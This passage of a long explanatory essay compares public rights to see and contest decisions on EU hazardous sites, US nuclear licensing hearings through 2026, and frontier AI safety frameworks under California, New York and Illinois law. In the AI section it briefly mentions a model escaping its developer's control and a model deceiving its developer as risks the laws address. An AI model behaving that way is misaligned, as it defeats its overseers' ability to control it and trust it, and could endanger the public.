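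The convention also gives people a right to participate in decisions about major industrial projects. The authority must tell the public about a project early, accept comments and take "due account" of them. Under Article 9, people can go to a court or similar body to challenge the handling of an information request, a project decision or other alleged breaches of environmental law. These procedures must be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive.

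The EU applies the participation rules mainly through its Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, whose current version dates from 2011 and was amended in 2014. The developer writes the environmental report. Under Article 6, the authority must notify the public early and make the report available, along with the main advice it has received. The "public concerned", meaning people who are likely to be affected by the decision or have an interest in it, must have at least 30 days to comment while all options are still open. The authority must then take the comments into account and publish the reasons for its decision.

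Article 11 lets the public concerned challenge the "substantive or procedural legality" of the decision, so a court can consider whether the authority broke an environmental rule as well as whether it consulted properly. Each country sets its own test for which individuals can sue. Some require a sufficient interest in the decision, while others, such as Germany, require that the decision impair one of the plaintiff's own rights.

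### Groups that need no injury

An environmental group can meet Article 11's test without showing that anyone has been harmed. If the group promotes environmental protection and meets the requirements of national law, the directive treats it as having a sufficient interest and as having rights that a project can impair. By contrast, an American group generally has to identify a member who faces a concrete injury, because concern for the environment is not enough.

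A national government could undo this by setting requirements that were too hard to meet. Sweden allowed only associations with at least 2,000 members to appeal against certain environmental decisions, and its government acknowledged that only two associations in the country qualified. A local group in Stockholm had too few members to contest a tunnel for electricity cables that would affect groundwater in the Djurgården area. In the *Djurgården* ruling of 2009, the EU Court of Justice held that the threshold was unlawful. Sweden had suggested that a small group could ask one of the two qualifying associations to sue for it, but the court found that this was no substitute for the group's own access to court.

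The court also held that members of the public concerned could bring a legal challenge regardless of their part in the earlier consultation. This is more generous than the American practice of disregarding objections that nobody raised in public comments. It also disadvantages the developer, who may hear a new argument only after the authority has decided.

The *Trianel* case of 2011 concerned which arguments an environmental group could make in court. The German branch of Friends of the Earth opposed a coal-fired power station at Lünen, near several protected natural areas. German law let claimants rely only on rules that protected individuals, and rules about wildlife habitats protect the general public. The group could therefore sue but could not use its main argument. The EU court held that environmental groups must be able to rely on EU environmental rules even when those rules do not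 protect individual interests. Otherwise, nobody could have enforced many of them.

Standing enabled the group to get the plant's preliminary approval annulled in a German court later that year, but not to stop the project. The authority approved the plant again, and it opened in 2013.

European groups do not have this access for every kind of decision. No general EU directive implements the Aarhus right to challenge breaches of environmental law outside project approvals. The European Commission proposed one in 2003 but withdrew it in 2014 because governments could not agree. Ritter and colleagues, who advocate wider access, also list obstacles within member states, including restrictive standing rules, high costs, and judges who review decisions too narrowly.

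### From the Seveso accident to Seveso III

On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant north of Milan and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, over Seveso and neighbouring towns. Residents learned what was in the cloud more than a week later. The authorities eventually evacuated more than 700 people.

The first Seveso directive followed in 1982. It required governments to make sure that people at risk knew the safety measures and how to behave in an accident, but it gave them no role in questioning the plant. In 1984, disasters at Bhopal in India and in Mexico City killed many people living beside hazardous sites. The European Union responded in 1996 with *Council Directive 96/82/EC*, or Seveso II, which introduced controls on what could be built near such sites. It also opened safety reports to the public and required governments to let people give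 their opinion on new sites, some modifications, and development nearby.

Seveso III, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), expanded that right to give an opinion into a procedure modelled on the Aarhus Convention, with access to the courts. The directive does not cover radiation hazards or military sites. Sites fall into a lower or an upper tier according to the quantity of dangerous substances they hold, and only operators of upper-tier sites must write a safety report. In the report, the operator must identify possible major accidents and show that it has taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their consequences. It must review the report at least every five years. A public authority examines the report and must prohibit the site from operating if the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient.

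Article 15 of the directive gives the public concerned a say on plans for new sites, on significant modifications that raise land-use questions, and on new housing, roads or other development nearby that could make an accident more likely or more harmful. It does not give them a vote or a right to a hearing. Neighbours can read the safety report, but Article 15 does not entitle them to contest it. Countries may offer more, but Article 15 does not require any consultation during the five-year reviews of a plant that keeps operating in the same way.

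Access to the safety report is also incomplete. Under Article 14, the authority must make an upper-tier site's report available on request, but Article 22 allows it to withhold parts for reasons such as commercial confidentiality or public security. The person asking then gets an amended version, which may be a non-technical summary but must include at least general information about the hazards and their possible effects. Seveso II let an operator ask for parts to be withheld, and Seveso III also lets the authority withhold them without such a request.

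Under Article 23, a person whose request for information failed can challenge the refusal, and the public concerned can use the court procedures of the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive in Article 15 cases. An operator must be able to appeal if the authority shuts its site, but the directive gives neighbours no matching appeal when the authority lets a site stay open.

### One resident and one chlorine tank

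Suppose a resident lives 400 metres from an upper-tier chemical works, and the operator wants to add a second chlorine tank. The operator must tell the authority in advance and update the safety report where necessary. The extra chlorine could extend the danger zone across the resident's street, so the project also raises land-use questions and falls under Article 15.

She starts with what is already online, including the site's activities, its main dangerous substances, a summary of its main accident scenarios, and the date of the last inspection. She asks for the safety report and receives a version without the detailed layout of the tanks. She learns from the public notice what the operator proposes, which decisions are possible, and where and by what date she can comment. She can also see the main reports and advice that the authority held when it issued the notice, as far as national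 law allows. If the tank needs an environmental impact assessment, she can also read the developer's report.

She finds that the operator's evacuation estimate leaves out a nursery that opened last year. She sends the authority the nursery's address and opening hours, and proposes a smaller tank with automatic shut-off valves. The authority must take her comment into account before it decides, then publish its reasons and explain how it used the consultation results. But it may approve the tank unchanged, and EU law does not entitle her to question the operator's engineer.

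If the authority does approve the tank, she can sue. She might argue that it withheld a report, allowed too little time for comment, or disregarded its duty to consider safe distances. A judge could annul the approval on any of these grounds but is unlikely to recalculate how far the gas would spread. In a country with a rights-based test, she would have to connect her case to her own health or property. A recognised environmental group could bring the same case without showing such a connection.

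Her rights depend heavily on which decision or document she objects to.

| What she objects to | What she can read | What she can say beforehand | What Article 23 lets her take to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the new tank | The notice, the main reports and advice, and later the reasons | Comments that the authority must take into account | The approval |
| The safety report | The report on request, without confidential parts | Nothing, unless national law allows it | Only a refusal or failure to provide it |
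| The emergency plan for the area outside the site | A public summary of the arrangements | An opinion when the authority first draws up the plan or substantially changes it | Only a refusal or failure to provide information |
| Poor safety practice at the existing plant | The date of the last inspection, with more detail on request | A complaint, which inspectors must investigate if it is serious | Only a refusal or failure to provide information |

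National law may add to the last column, and the Aarhus Convention's general right to challenge breaches of environmental law might help her. But that right is the one without a general EU directive, so her prospects would vary by country.

### Evidence on practice

Official monitoring covers in detail whether authorities publish information, but hardly covers whether anyone uses it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) summarises what all 27 member states reported for 2019 to 2022. There were 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022, about 43% of them in the upper tier. Basic information was permanently available for 96% of sites. Neighbours of 96% of upper-tier sites were actively given safety instructions, up from 91% in the previous period. Emergency planning did worse, partly because of the pandemic, with 21% of the plans for areas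 outside the sites untested for more than three years. Nine countries prohibited the operation of 67 sites over serious deficiencies.

The Commission's report gives no figures on Article 15, such as the number of consultations, respondents, changed projects or resulting lawsuits. It credits the directive with helping to keep major accidents rare, but accident counts are not enough to isolate the directive's effect, let alone that of public comment. The counts are also inconsistent. The conclusion gives 22 major accidents a year, but the report lists 62 over four years, or about 16 a year. The higher figure fits only if it includes near misses.

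The 96% figures look less impressive beside *Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024), which describes workshops that the Commission's research centre held in 2022 with inspectors from 25 European countries. Inspectors from nearly all the countries said their systems did not actively check whether people had read or understood the information. Technical experts generally wrote it, and Struckl and Wood doubted that the public would understand it. In eight countries, the operator alone was responsible for distributing it. The inspectors were describing their own systems, and nobody surveyed residents, so the workshops cannot show how much people living near these sites know.

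Struckl and Wood also observe that many residents take no interest in a hazardous site until something prompts them, such as a bad smell or a wish to keep more industry away from their homes. Article 15 suits that pattern fairly well because it invites comments when somebody wants to build, but it is poorly suited to a site whose safety slowly deteriorates without visible change.

Broader research on environmental decisions is more encouraging, but it provides little evidence about comment periods. In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002), Thomas Beierle scored 239 published case studies of public involvement in US environmental decisions. Most contained evidence that participants had improved on the status quo or had contributed new information, ideas or analysis. More intensive processes, such as negotiations aimed at consensus, tended to score higher. However, researchers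 may prefer to write up notable cases, and the study had no comparable set of decisions made without public involvement. A National Academies panel reviewed a wider range of evidence in 2008 and reached a similarly favorable conclusion, provided that agencies run the process well.

Measuring the effect on a particular project is harder. One method is to compare the draft environmental statement with the final one and trace the changes to comments. This can miss changes made before anything was published, such as a developer moving a tank because objections were likely. It can also credit the public with a change that the regulator's staff would have demanded anyway. But it does show what changed after people saw the analysis, and the comparison will be impossible for any US agency that stops publishing drafts.

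## Narrower and faster nuclear hearings, 1981 to 2026

Congress was pressing the NRC to finish its hearings sooner while environmental laws were giving more people a say in more decisions. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had given intervenors new safety questions to raise, and utilities were close to completing plants that still lacked operating licences. In 1980 the House Appropriations Committee told the NRC that it was not funding the agency to decide "whether nuclear energy should or should not continue to be developed", because Congress had already settled that. According to the NRC's history of its admission rules, the committee also demanded monthly progress reports. The committee still wanted the agency to apply the lessons of the accident, so hearings had to cover more issues in less time.

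The Commission first tried to speed up hearings without changing its rules. In 1981 it told licensing boards to limit the written questions that parties could send each other, since answering them took staff time and could delay a hearing without shortening it. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, thought this was not enough, and that November he set up a seven-member task force to look for ways to make "a basic overhaul" of the process. It was led by James Tourtellotte, the NRC lawyer who had blamed the structure of hearings for delay.

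Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the licensing board panel, published an article in 1982 titled *Nuclear Licensing: Innovation through Evolution in Administrative Hearings*. He too described "inefficiencies, delays, and expense", but his title suggests that he preferred adapting the existing hearing to replacing it.

The agency tightened only one of its two entry tests, the one for contentions. It left the test for standing fairly open, and boards kept the discretion that the Pebble Springs ruling had given them to admit people who lacked standing but could be useful.

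### The 1989 rule

The change took until August 1989. From then on, a petitioner had to support each contention with a concise statement of facts or expert opinion, citing the sources, and show a genuine dispute with the applicant on an issue that mattered to the decision. The intervenors in the Shearon Harris case had not faced these requirements. Petitioners still did not have to prove their case to be admitted to the hearing.

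The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, challenged the rule in court. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act entitled petitioners to a hearing on request, but the rule would make them produce evidence before the staff had published its safety and environmental reviews. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 1990. It gave the agency wide discretion over what counts as a proper request, and noted that petitioners could file late contentions if the staff's reviews revealed something new. The court left open the possibility that the NRC could break the law in a future case by applying its lateness rules too strictly.

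The same court had set a limit on that discretion in 1984. The NRC had tried to keep the results of emergency drills out of licensing hearings, although it relied on those results in deciding whether to license a plant. The court held that the agency could not exclude an issue material to its licensing decision. The NRC could still demand more support for an objection on such an issue.

### The 2004 rule

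The next big revision changed what happened after a board had admitted a contention. NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) recounts that the Commission had already issued a policy statement in 1998 urging boards to manage cases more tightly. By 2004 the Commission expected a wave of applications for new facilities, licence renewals and waste storage, and wanted a simpler kind of hearing ready for them.

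Until 2004, contested reactor hearings resembled civil trials. A rule adopted that year made a less formal procedure, Subpart L, the default for most cases. Before the hearing, parties automatically disclose relevant documents instead of demanding them from each other and questioning witnesses under oath. They submit testimony in writing, and at the hearing the judges ask most of the questions, including ones the parties suggest. A party can cross-examine a witness only if the judges find this necessary for an adequate record. The trial-like procedure, Subpart G, remained for a few kinds of case, such as disputes that depend on whether an eyewitness is telling the truth.

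The rule changes were hard on groups that had no witnesses of their own and had therefore relied on cross-examination. The 1989 rule required them to have facts or an expert before they could enter a hearing, and the 2004 rule took away their right to question the other side's experts.

Citizens Awareness Network, an antinuclear group from New England, and other public-interest organisations sued, arguing that hearings without full discovery and cross-examination violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets minimum standards for formal hearings. In December 2004 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for the NRC because the act guarantees only as much cross-examination as a full and true disclosure of the facts requires, and the new rule allowed for that. The court warned that its decision would not protect the NRC if boards later refused cross-examination where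 a case needed it.

### The admissibility test at Oyster Creek

The 2004 rule also placed the requirements for contentions in one paragraph, 10 CFR 2.309(f)(1). A board must reject a contention that fails any of the paragraph's six general requirements. The licence renewal for Oyster Creek, a reactor on the New Jersey shore, shows how they work.

The Oyster Creek reactor had run since 1969, and its 40-year licence was due to expire in April 2009. Its owner, AmerGen, applied in July 2005 for another 20 years. The base of the reactor's steel containment shell had once rested against a bed of sand, and water had leaked into the sand and corroded the outside of the shell. An earlier owner removed the sand in 1992 and coated the steel with epoxy. AmerGen proposed to inspect the coating visually during the renewal period, but not to keep measuring the thickness of the steel beneath it.

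Six citizens' groups filed a contention about this omission. The table sets it against the test.

| Part of the test | What the petitioner must supply | The groups' corrosion contention |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Issue | A specific statement of the legal or factual issue | AmerGen's plan for managing corrosion in the sand bed region was inadequate |
| (ii) Basis | A brief explanation of the reasons for the objection | Corrosion had thinned the shell there before and could do so again |
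| (iii) Scope | A showing that the issue belongs in this kind of case | Renewal cases concern the ageing of long-lived equipment, and corrosion is a form of ageing |
| (iv) Materiality | A link to a finding the NRC must make | The NRC had to find that AmerGen would manage the effects of ageing |
| (v) Support | Facts or expert opinion, with references | The plant's documented history of corrosion |
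| (vi) Genuine dispute | The passages of the application in dispute, or a required item that is missing | The application included no periodic thickness measurements in that region |

Many objections fail because they are out of scope, including any direct attack on an NRC regulation. The agency also handles subjects such as emergency planning through day-to-day regulation and treats them as outside the scope of license renewal. An accurate objection can still fail as immaterial if correcting the mistake would not change any finding. Under the sixth part, an objection that the applicant has already answered does not raise a genuine dispute unless the petitioner explains what is wrong with the answer, so petitioners who have not read the application closely can fail this part.

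A seventh requirement applies only when a plant built under a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, is nearly ready to load fuel. By then the NRC has approved the design and set criteria that the finished plant must meet. The challenger must make a preliminary showing that the plant has missed or will miss one of these criteria, and explain the danger that would follow. The Commission itself decides whether to grant the hearing in these cases, according to NRC's *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions*.

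The licensing board admitted the corrosion contention in February 2006. New Jersey had standing because the reactor was inside its borders, but the board rejected all three of the state's contentions. One was that AmerGen should have analysed an aircraft attack on the plant. The NRC considered terrorism outside the scope of an environmental review for renewal, and the federal appeals court for the region agreed in 2009. In 2006, a different appeals court had required the NRC to consider terrorism in its environmental review of a waste store in California, so whether a contention about terrorism was admissible depended partly on the plant's location.

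In spring 2006 AmerGen promised to measure the thickness of the shell in the sand bed region. The promise was a success for the groups, but it almost ended their case, because the board dismissed their contention once the omission no longer existed. The groups then filed a new contention attacking the promised programme. The board admitted only the part about how often AmerGen would take measurements, and held a hearing on it in September 2007. By then the company was proposing to measure every four years.

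The board ruled for AmerGen that December, finding that this was frequent enough to catch renewed corrosion before the shell became too thin. One of the three judges wrote separately that he wanted a more detailed structural analysis of the shell. The groups later tried and failed to reopen the case with a new contention about metal fatigue. In its 2008 ruling on that attempt, the Commission said that participation in a hearing "is not automatic". The Commission renewed the licence in April 2009, the day before the old one was due to expire, and a federal court upheld the renewal in 2011.

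The groups lost the rulings, but they gained a safety measure that a count of rulings would miss. AmerGen's application had offered no regular thickness measurements at the most corroded part of the shell, and the renewed licence came with measurements every four years. AmerGen promised the change within weeks of the board's decision to admit the contention. The groups cannot take all the credit, since the NRC's staff was reviewing the same corrosion and might have demanded the same change.

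### Who counts as a neighbour

The Oyster Creek groups did not have to show that an accident was likely. The NRC's 50-mile presumption applies to licence renewals as well as construction permits, operating licences, combined licences and some amendments. It also covers people who do not live in the area but have frequent contacts there. It is more generous than the boards' usual practice in the 1970s.

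Applicants challenged the presumption in 2009, in cases about a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and another at the Fermi site in Michigan. They relied on the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, which requires an injury to be "actual or imminent, not conjectural or hypothetical". They argued that a neighbour's injury is only hypothetical because a serious release of radiation is very improbable.

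The applicants wanted standing to depend on the probability that a reactor would injure a particular neighbour, which is the chance of a release multiplied by the chance that a release would harm that person. The Commission considered only the second probability. It reasoned that people within 50 miles would "face a realistic threat of harm" if a release happened, however unlikely the release was. It called the presumption "simply a shortcut" and saw no conflict with the federal courts' test.

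Suppose an applicant estimates the chance of a major release at one in a million a year, or about one in 25,000 over a 40-year licence. If the NRC required a risk of at least one in 10,000 for standing, nobody could contest the plant, not even a family living at its fence. The family might believe that the true risk was ten times higher, which would exceed the threshold. But they could not get a hearing on the applicant's estimate without first disproving it. The licensing board in the Calvert Cliffs case rejected a threshold partly for this reason.

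The board also reasoned that the presumption would be lawful even if it departed from the courts' test. The constitutional limits on federal courts do not bind the NRC, so it may admit people a court would turn away, as long as its presumption is reasonable and fits the Atomic Energy Act. A later Commission could presumably use the same discretion to narrow the presumption.

People who establish standing through the risk of radiation can raise objections unrelated to radiation. In 2009, in a case about a Nebraska uranium mine, the Commission confirmed that petitioners may pursue any admissible contention that could lead to the denial of the licence and so relieve their injury. This rule let the intervenors at Calvert Cliffs contend that the company behind the new reactor was under foreign control, which the Atomic Energy Act forbids. By 2012 the French utility EDF owned the company outright.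 The board ruled that the company was ineligible for a licence, the Commission upheld the decision in 2013, and the company later withdrew its application.

A similar contention would be much harder to win today. According to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, the NRC issued a rule in April 2026 to relax its foreign-ownership restrictions for companies from India and from members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes France. The agency did not have to change its hearing procedures, because a contention must rest on a legal requirement and has no basis once that requirement is removed.

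### Holtec

Holtec International, a nuclear equipment company, applied in 2017 to store used reactor fuel in the New Mexico desert until the country had a permanent repository. The 50-mile presumption applies to reactors, so challengers had to establish standing from the details of the site. Several did, but the licensing board found no admissible contention in any of their petitions and never held an evidentiary hearing.

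The antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear objected that Holtec's application allowed for the US Department of Energy to own the fuel. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, the department generally cannot take ownership of utilities' used fuel until a permanent repository opens. Holtec did not deny this and hoped Congress would change the law, but it could also do business with the utilities that already owned the fuel. The board saw no genuine dispute because both sides read the law the same way, and it presumed that Holtec and the department would comply. In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the NRC's refusal to admit this contention and the others before it.

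At Oyster Creek, the groups had pointed to a specific omission in the programme for one part of the plant, which a board could order the company to correct. Beyond Nuclear objected that the NRC should not have been considering the application at all. The objection arguably deserved an answer, because the application described an arrangement that the law did not allow. But the sixth part of the test requires a dispute between the parties, and once the applicant conceded the point, there was no dispute left for a hearing to resolve.

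Failing the admissibility test now limits a challenger's access to the courts as well as to the hearing. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *NRC v. Texas*, about a similar waste store planned in west Texas. The state had commented on the NRC's draft environmental statement but had not sought to intervene. A local landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, had tried to intervene, but the NRC had turned it down. A lower court nevertheless heard their case and annulled the licence. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that only parties to the licensing proceeding could ask a court to review the licence. Would-be intervenors can appeal against their exclusion, but if they lose that appeal they cannot contest the licence itself.

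In 2023, New Mexico passed a law against storing such waste without the state's consent. Holtec gave up its site there in 2025.

### New deadlines from Congress and the president

Congress addressed delay again in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which aims to speed up the deployment of new reactors. For some combined licences, mainly those for approved designs at or beside existing nuclear sites, the NRC must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting the application. It must complete any hearings within 24 months and decide within 25.

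President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He ordered the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors of every type and one year for decisions on letting existing reactors keep running. He also directed the agency to streamline public hearings and to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

The NRC had two sets of hearings to shorten and started with the mandatory ones. Under a process adopted in 2024, it simplified these hearings for the Kemmerer power reactor in Wyoming and the Hermes 2 test reactor in Tennessee (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, 2026). Its 2026 policy of holding them early in the staff's review applies to both pending and future applications (Exchange Monitor, 2026).

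NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule issued in April, made this possible by deleting two provisions that listed the environmental findings a presiding officer had to make before the agency granted a permit or licence. Those provisions closely followed the wording of the 1971 Calvert Cliffs judgment on what boards must examine for themselves. The NRC holds that the law requires a mandatory hearing but does not require detailed findings from it. That may be right under the Atomic Energy Act, but the 1971 judgment rested on the National Environmental Policy Act, and a future challenger could argue that the agency has removed from its rules a duty the court placed on it.

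### From the March proposal to the November rule

Contested hearings were the harder problem. The NRC's schedules allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, but it usually ran substantially longer. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal published on 3 March, the NRC conceded that its existing milestones would overshoot the president's deadlines in most cases, often by a wide margin. The agency gave the public 30 days to comment on the proposal.

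The main change was to start hearings before the staff finished its technical review. The NRC designed the schedule to fit two complete, consecutive rounds of litigation within the 18-month or one-year limit. The first would deal with contentions filed at the start, and the second with those prompted by new information.

Under the proposal, the record would close on a set date, normally the day the board's first decision was due. Anyone who filed a contention later would have to meet the NRC's stricter test for reopening a case, which requires a significant issue that would probably change the result. The NRC also wanted to stop challengers from delaying a licence merely by filing a new contention shortly before the agency was ready to grant it, so such a contention would not count as pending until the board had found good reason for its lateness.

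Appeals fell outside the deadlines. A board's decision normally takes effect at once, so the NRC can issue a licence while the losing side is still appealing. That keeps appeals from delaying a project, but construction may already have started by the time an intervenor wins.

The final rule appeared on 3 November 2026. Gayed, the investment writer, sets out its three tracks:

| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for completing the hearing, counted from the notice |
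|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors that do not use an approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and most changes a licensee requests | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Smaller increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

Boards have 135 days to decide admitted contentions on the Standard track and 110 on the Focused track, and can extend these periods only in "extraordinary circumstances". The Standard target is the sum of the 60-day filing period, the 25 days for answers and seven for replies that the older rules allowed, 35 days for the board to rule on the request, and 135 days for its decision. The Focused target is the same sum with 30 days for the ruling and 110 for the decision. Most full proceedings should take longer, 11 to 13.5 months, which would leave time for later contentions.

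The shorter filing periods will affect many neighbours of existing plants. Through 2032, the NRC expects 31 applications to increase reactor output. Constellation Energy, which runs the largest US reactor fleet, accounts for 12, seven of which rely on more accurate measurement to justify a small increase. Neighbours of those seven reactors will have 30 days to find an expert and write a contention.

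The agency dropped its plans for fuller first filings and a separate round on standing, and it added 10 to 20 days to several of the proposed deadlines for decisions. The rule does not change who has standing or set a stricter standard for contentions, so the six-part test is unchanged.

The rule also reduces the information intervenors can expect to receive. The staff no longer has to compile a hearing file, the collection of documents relevant to the case, and parties generally do not have to disclose internal text and voice messages. Boards no longer have to hold oral hearings by default, and parties have 20 days, down from 25, to ask the Commission to review a decision.

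The rule also moves the licensing of uranium enrichment plants from the trial-like procedure to the simpler one. In its proposal, the NRC had described enrichment as the one exception to the prevailing view that informal hearings satisfy the Atomic Energy Act. The agency can cite the First Circuit's 2004 ruling, which found that the simpler procedure met the standards for formal hearings.

### The case for the rule and against it

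NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient", Newsroom America reported. Licensing boards remain in charge of contested cases because, according to the NRC's proposal, they are independent and have technical expertise. Applicants must meet the same safety standards as before. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), supported reform, arguing that many problems in contested hearings had nothing to do with any significant safety or environmental issue.

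The NRC projects net savings of $67.4 million between 2026 and 2030, of which $33.1 million would go to applicants. An applicant's work on an average contested proceeding would fall from 3,925 hours to 3,025. The agency's assumptions imply three to five evidentiary hearings a year nationwide. It assumes that a third of proceedings reach that stage, and the range depends on whether that means a third of all proceedings with a hearing request or only of those where a request is granted. These are forecasts, and the number of requests could rise with the number of applications.

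Some of the proposal's critics were lawyers who work for the industry. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm with a large nuclear practice, told the NRC that 20 days was too short for parties to search their records properly and disclose what was relevant. It wanted the agency to simplify the staff's hearing file rather than abolish it. It also feared that a fixed date for closing the record would encourage opponents to file new contentions just before it. An applicant must meet the same short deadlines as an intervenor, though it can usually assign more people to the work.

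Challengers' more basic objection is that they must make their case before the staff has published its own. The Union of Concerned Scientists had already raised this objection against the 1989 rule. Under the old schedule, intervenors had the staff's finished review by the time of the hearing, but now the hearing may take place before that review exists. The rule lets a hearing wait if the staff cannot yet take a position on a contention, but an intervenor whose expert needs more time has only the general exception for extraordinary circumstances.

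Oyster Creek gives some idea of what the faster schedule might change. The NRC announced the opportunity for a hearing in September 2005. As a licence renewal, the case would now follow the Focused track, and the first round would be due to end 217 days after the announcement, in April 2006. AmerGen promised that month to measure the shell, and it took the new measurements when it shut the plant for refuelling in October 2006. Both sides argued over them at the hearing a year later. On the new schedule, the groups would have had to raise those results in a second round of contentions or, under the closing date in the March proposal, meet the test for reopening the record.

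The groups might have done just as well under the faster schedule. AmerGen made its most important concession after the board admitted the contention and long before any witness testified, and the new rule leaves that stage largely unchanged. The later hearing let the groups test the company's evidence, but they lost. The new deadlines pose a greater risk to intervenors who depend on data the applicant has not yet collected than to those who can identify a gap in the application when it is filed.

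Opponents of the rule have 60 days from its publication, until early January 2027, to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

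## What the public can see and contest in frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

AI companies wrote their first safety plans while Congress and the NRC were trying to shorten reactor hearings. No law required the plans, and nobody had a right to a hearing on them. Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable.

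Because these were promises, a company could write a thin framework, publish it late or change it whenever it liked. In 2025, California's lawmakers found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but some of them reported too little and too inconsistently to protect the public. Three American states and the EU now have laws on the subject.

### What the state laws require

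The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capabilities that could make a model dangerous, the safeguards the company applies, and the risks of using models inside the company. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model might cause such an incident by, for example, helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

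A company can cover all ten subjects with a weak plan, because the law requires a description but sets no minimum level of safety. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish a compliant framework, makes misleading statements about its framework or does not follow it. The duty to follow the framework gives companies a reason to commit to less, since a promise to consider withholding a dangerous model is much harder to break than a promise to withhold it.

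New York copied much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but no information about the safety of its models, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can fine a company for failing to file, but only "after notice and hearing", which protects the developer.

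The New York office may also write rules, including rules that require developers to publish more. State agencies normally take comments on proposed rules, so the public could comment on what every developer must disclose, but not on whether a particular company's plan is adequate.

Illinois's law goes beyond the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026. Under the Act, the audits and the duty to publish a framework begin in 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents but cannot have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

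The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. An audit might therefore reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but the lack of a test would not count against a company that never promised one. California and New York both considered requiring audits but left them out. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required them from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence.

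The table compares the three state laws with the EU's rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Must the company publish its plan? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a redacted audit report | Only a summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk, and only if it signed the code |
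| What may it redact? | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Does an authority approve the plan? | No | No | No | No, but the Commission can require further safeguards |
| May the public comment on it? | No right to | No right to | No right to | No right to |
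| Who can enforce the duties? | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new state office for disclosure statements | Attorney general; the state emergency agency for disclosure statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Can a private person sue under the law? | Only over retaliation against certain employees | No | No | The Act creates no such right against model developers |

### One reader and one missing test

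Suppose a biologist reads a developer's framework and notices that its tests for biological risk leave out a common laboratory technique. SB 53 requires the developer to give the public a way to contact it, so she can send her objection, but the developer does not have to answer.

She could also write to California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports of critical safety incidents from anyone. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. A missing test is not an incident, since the definition requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. She could write to the attorney general, who alone can seek penalties but has no duty to reply. If the framework addresses all ten subjects, there may be no violation to pursue.

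An employee who manages safety risks for the developer is in a much stronger position than a member of the public. She can report a serious danger to the attorney general, and the developer cannot lawfully punish her for it. If it does, she can sue, and a court can order it to stop during the case. But the suit would concern only her treatment, and the court could not rewrite the developer's safety framework.

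Her city council could not help much either. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. There are sensible reasons for this, since a company could hardly follow a different safety plan in every city. But it rules out the level of government where people can usually get a hearing most easily.

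The developer makes the redactions itself. It must explain their nature and purpose as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, but the three state laws give readers no way to appeal. In this respect, readers have fewer rights than people living near a European chemical works, who can challenge a refusal to release the safety report.

### The European Union

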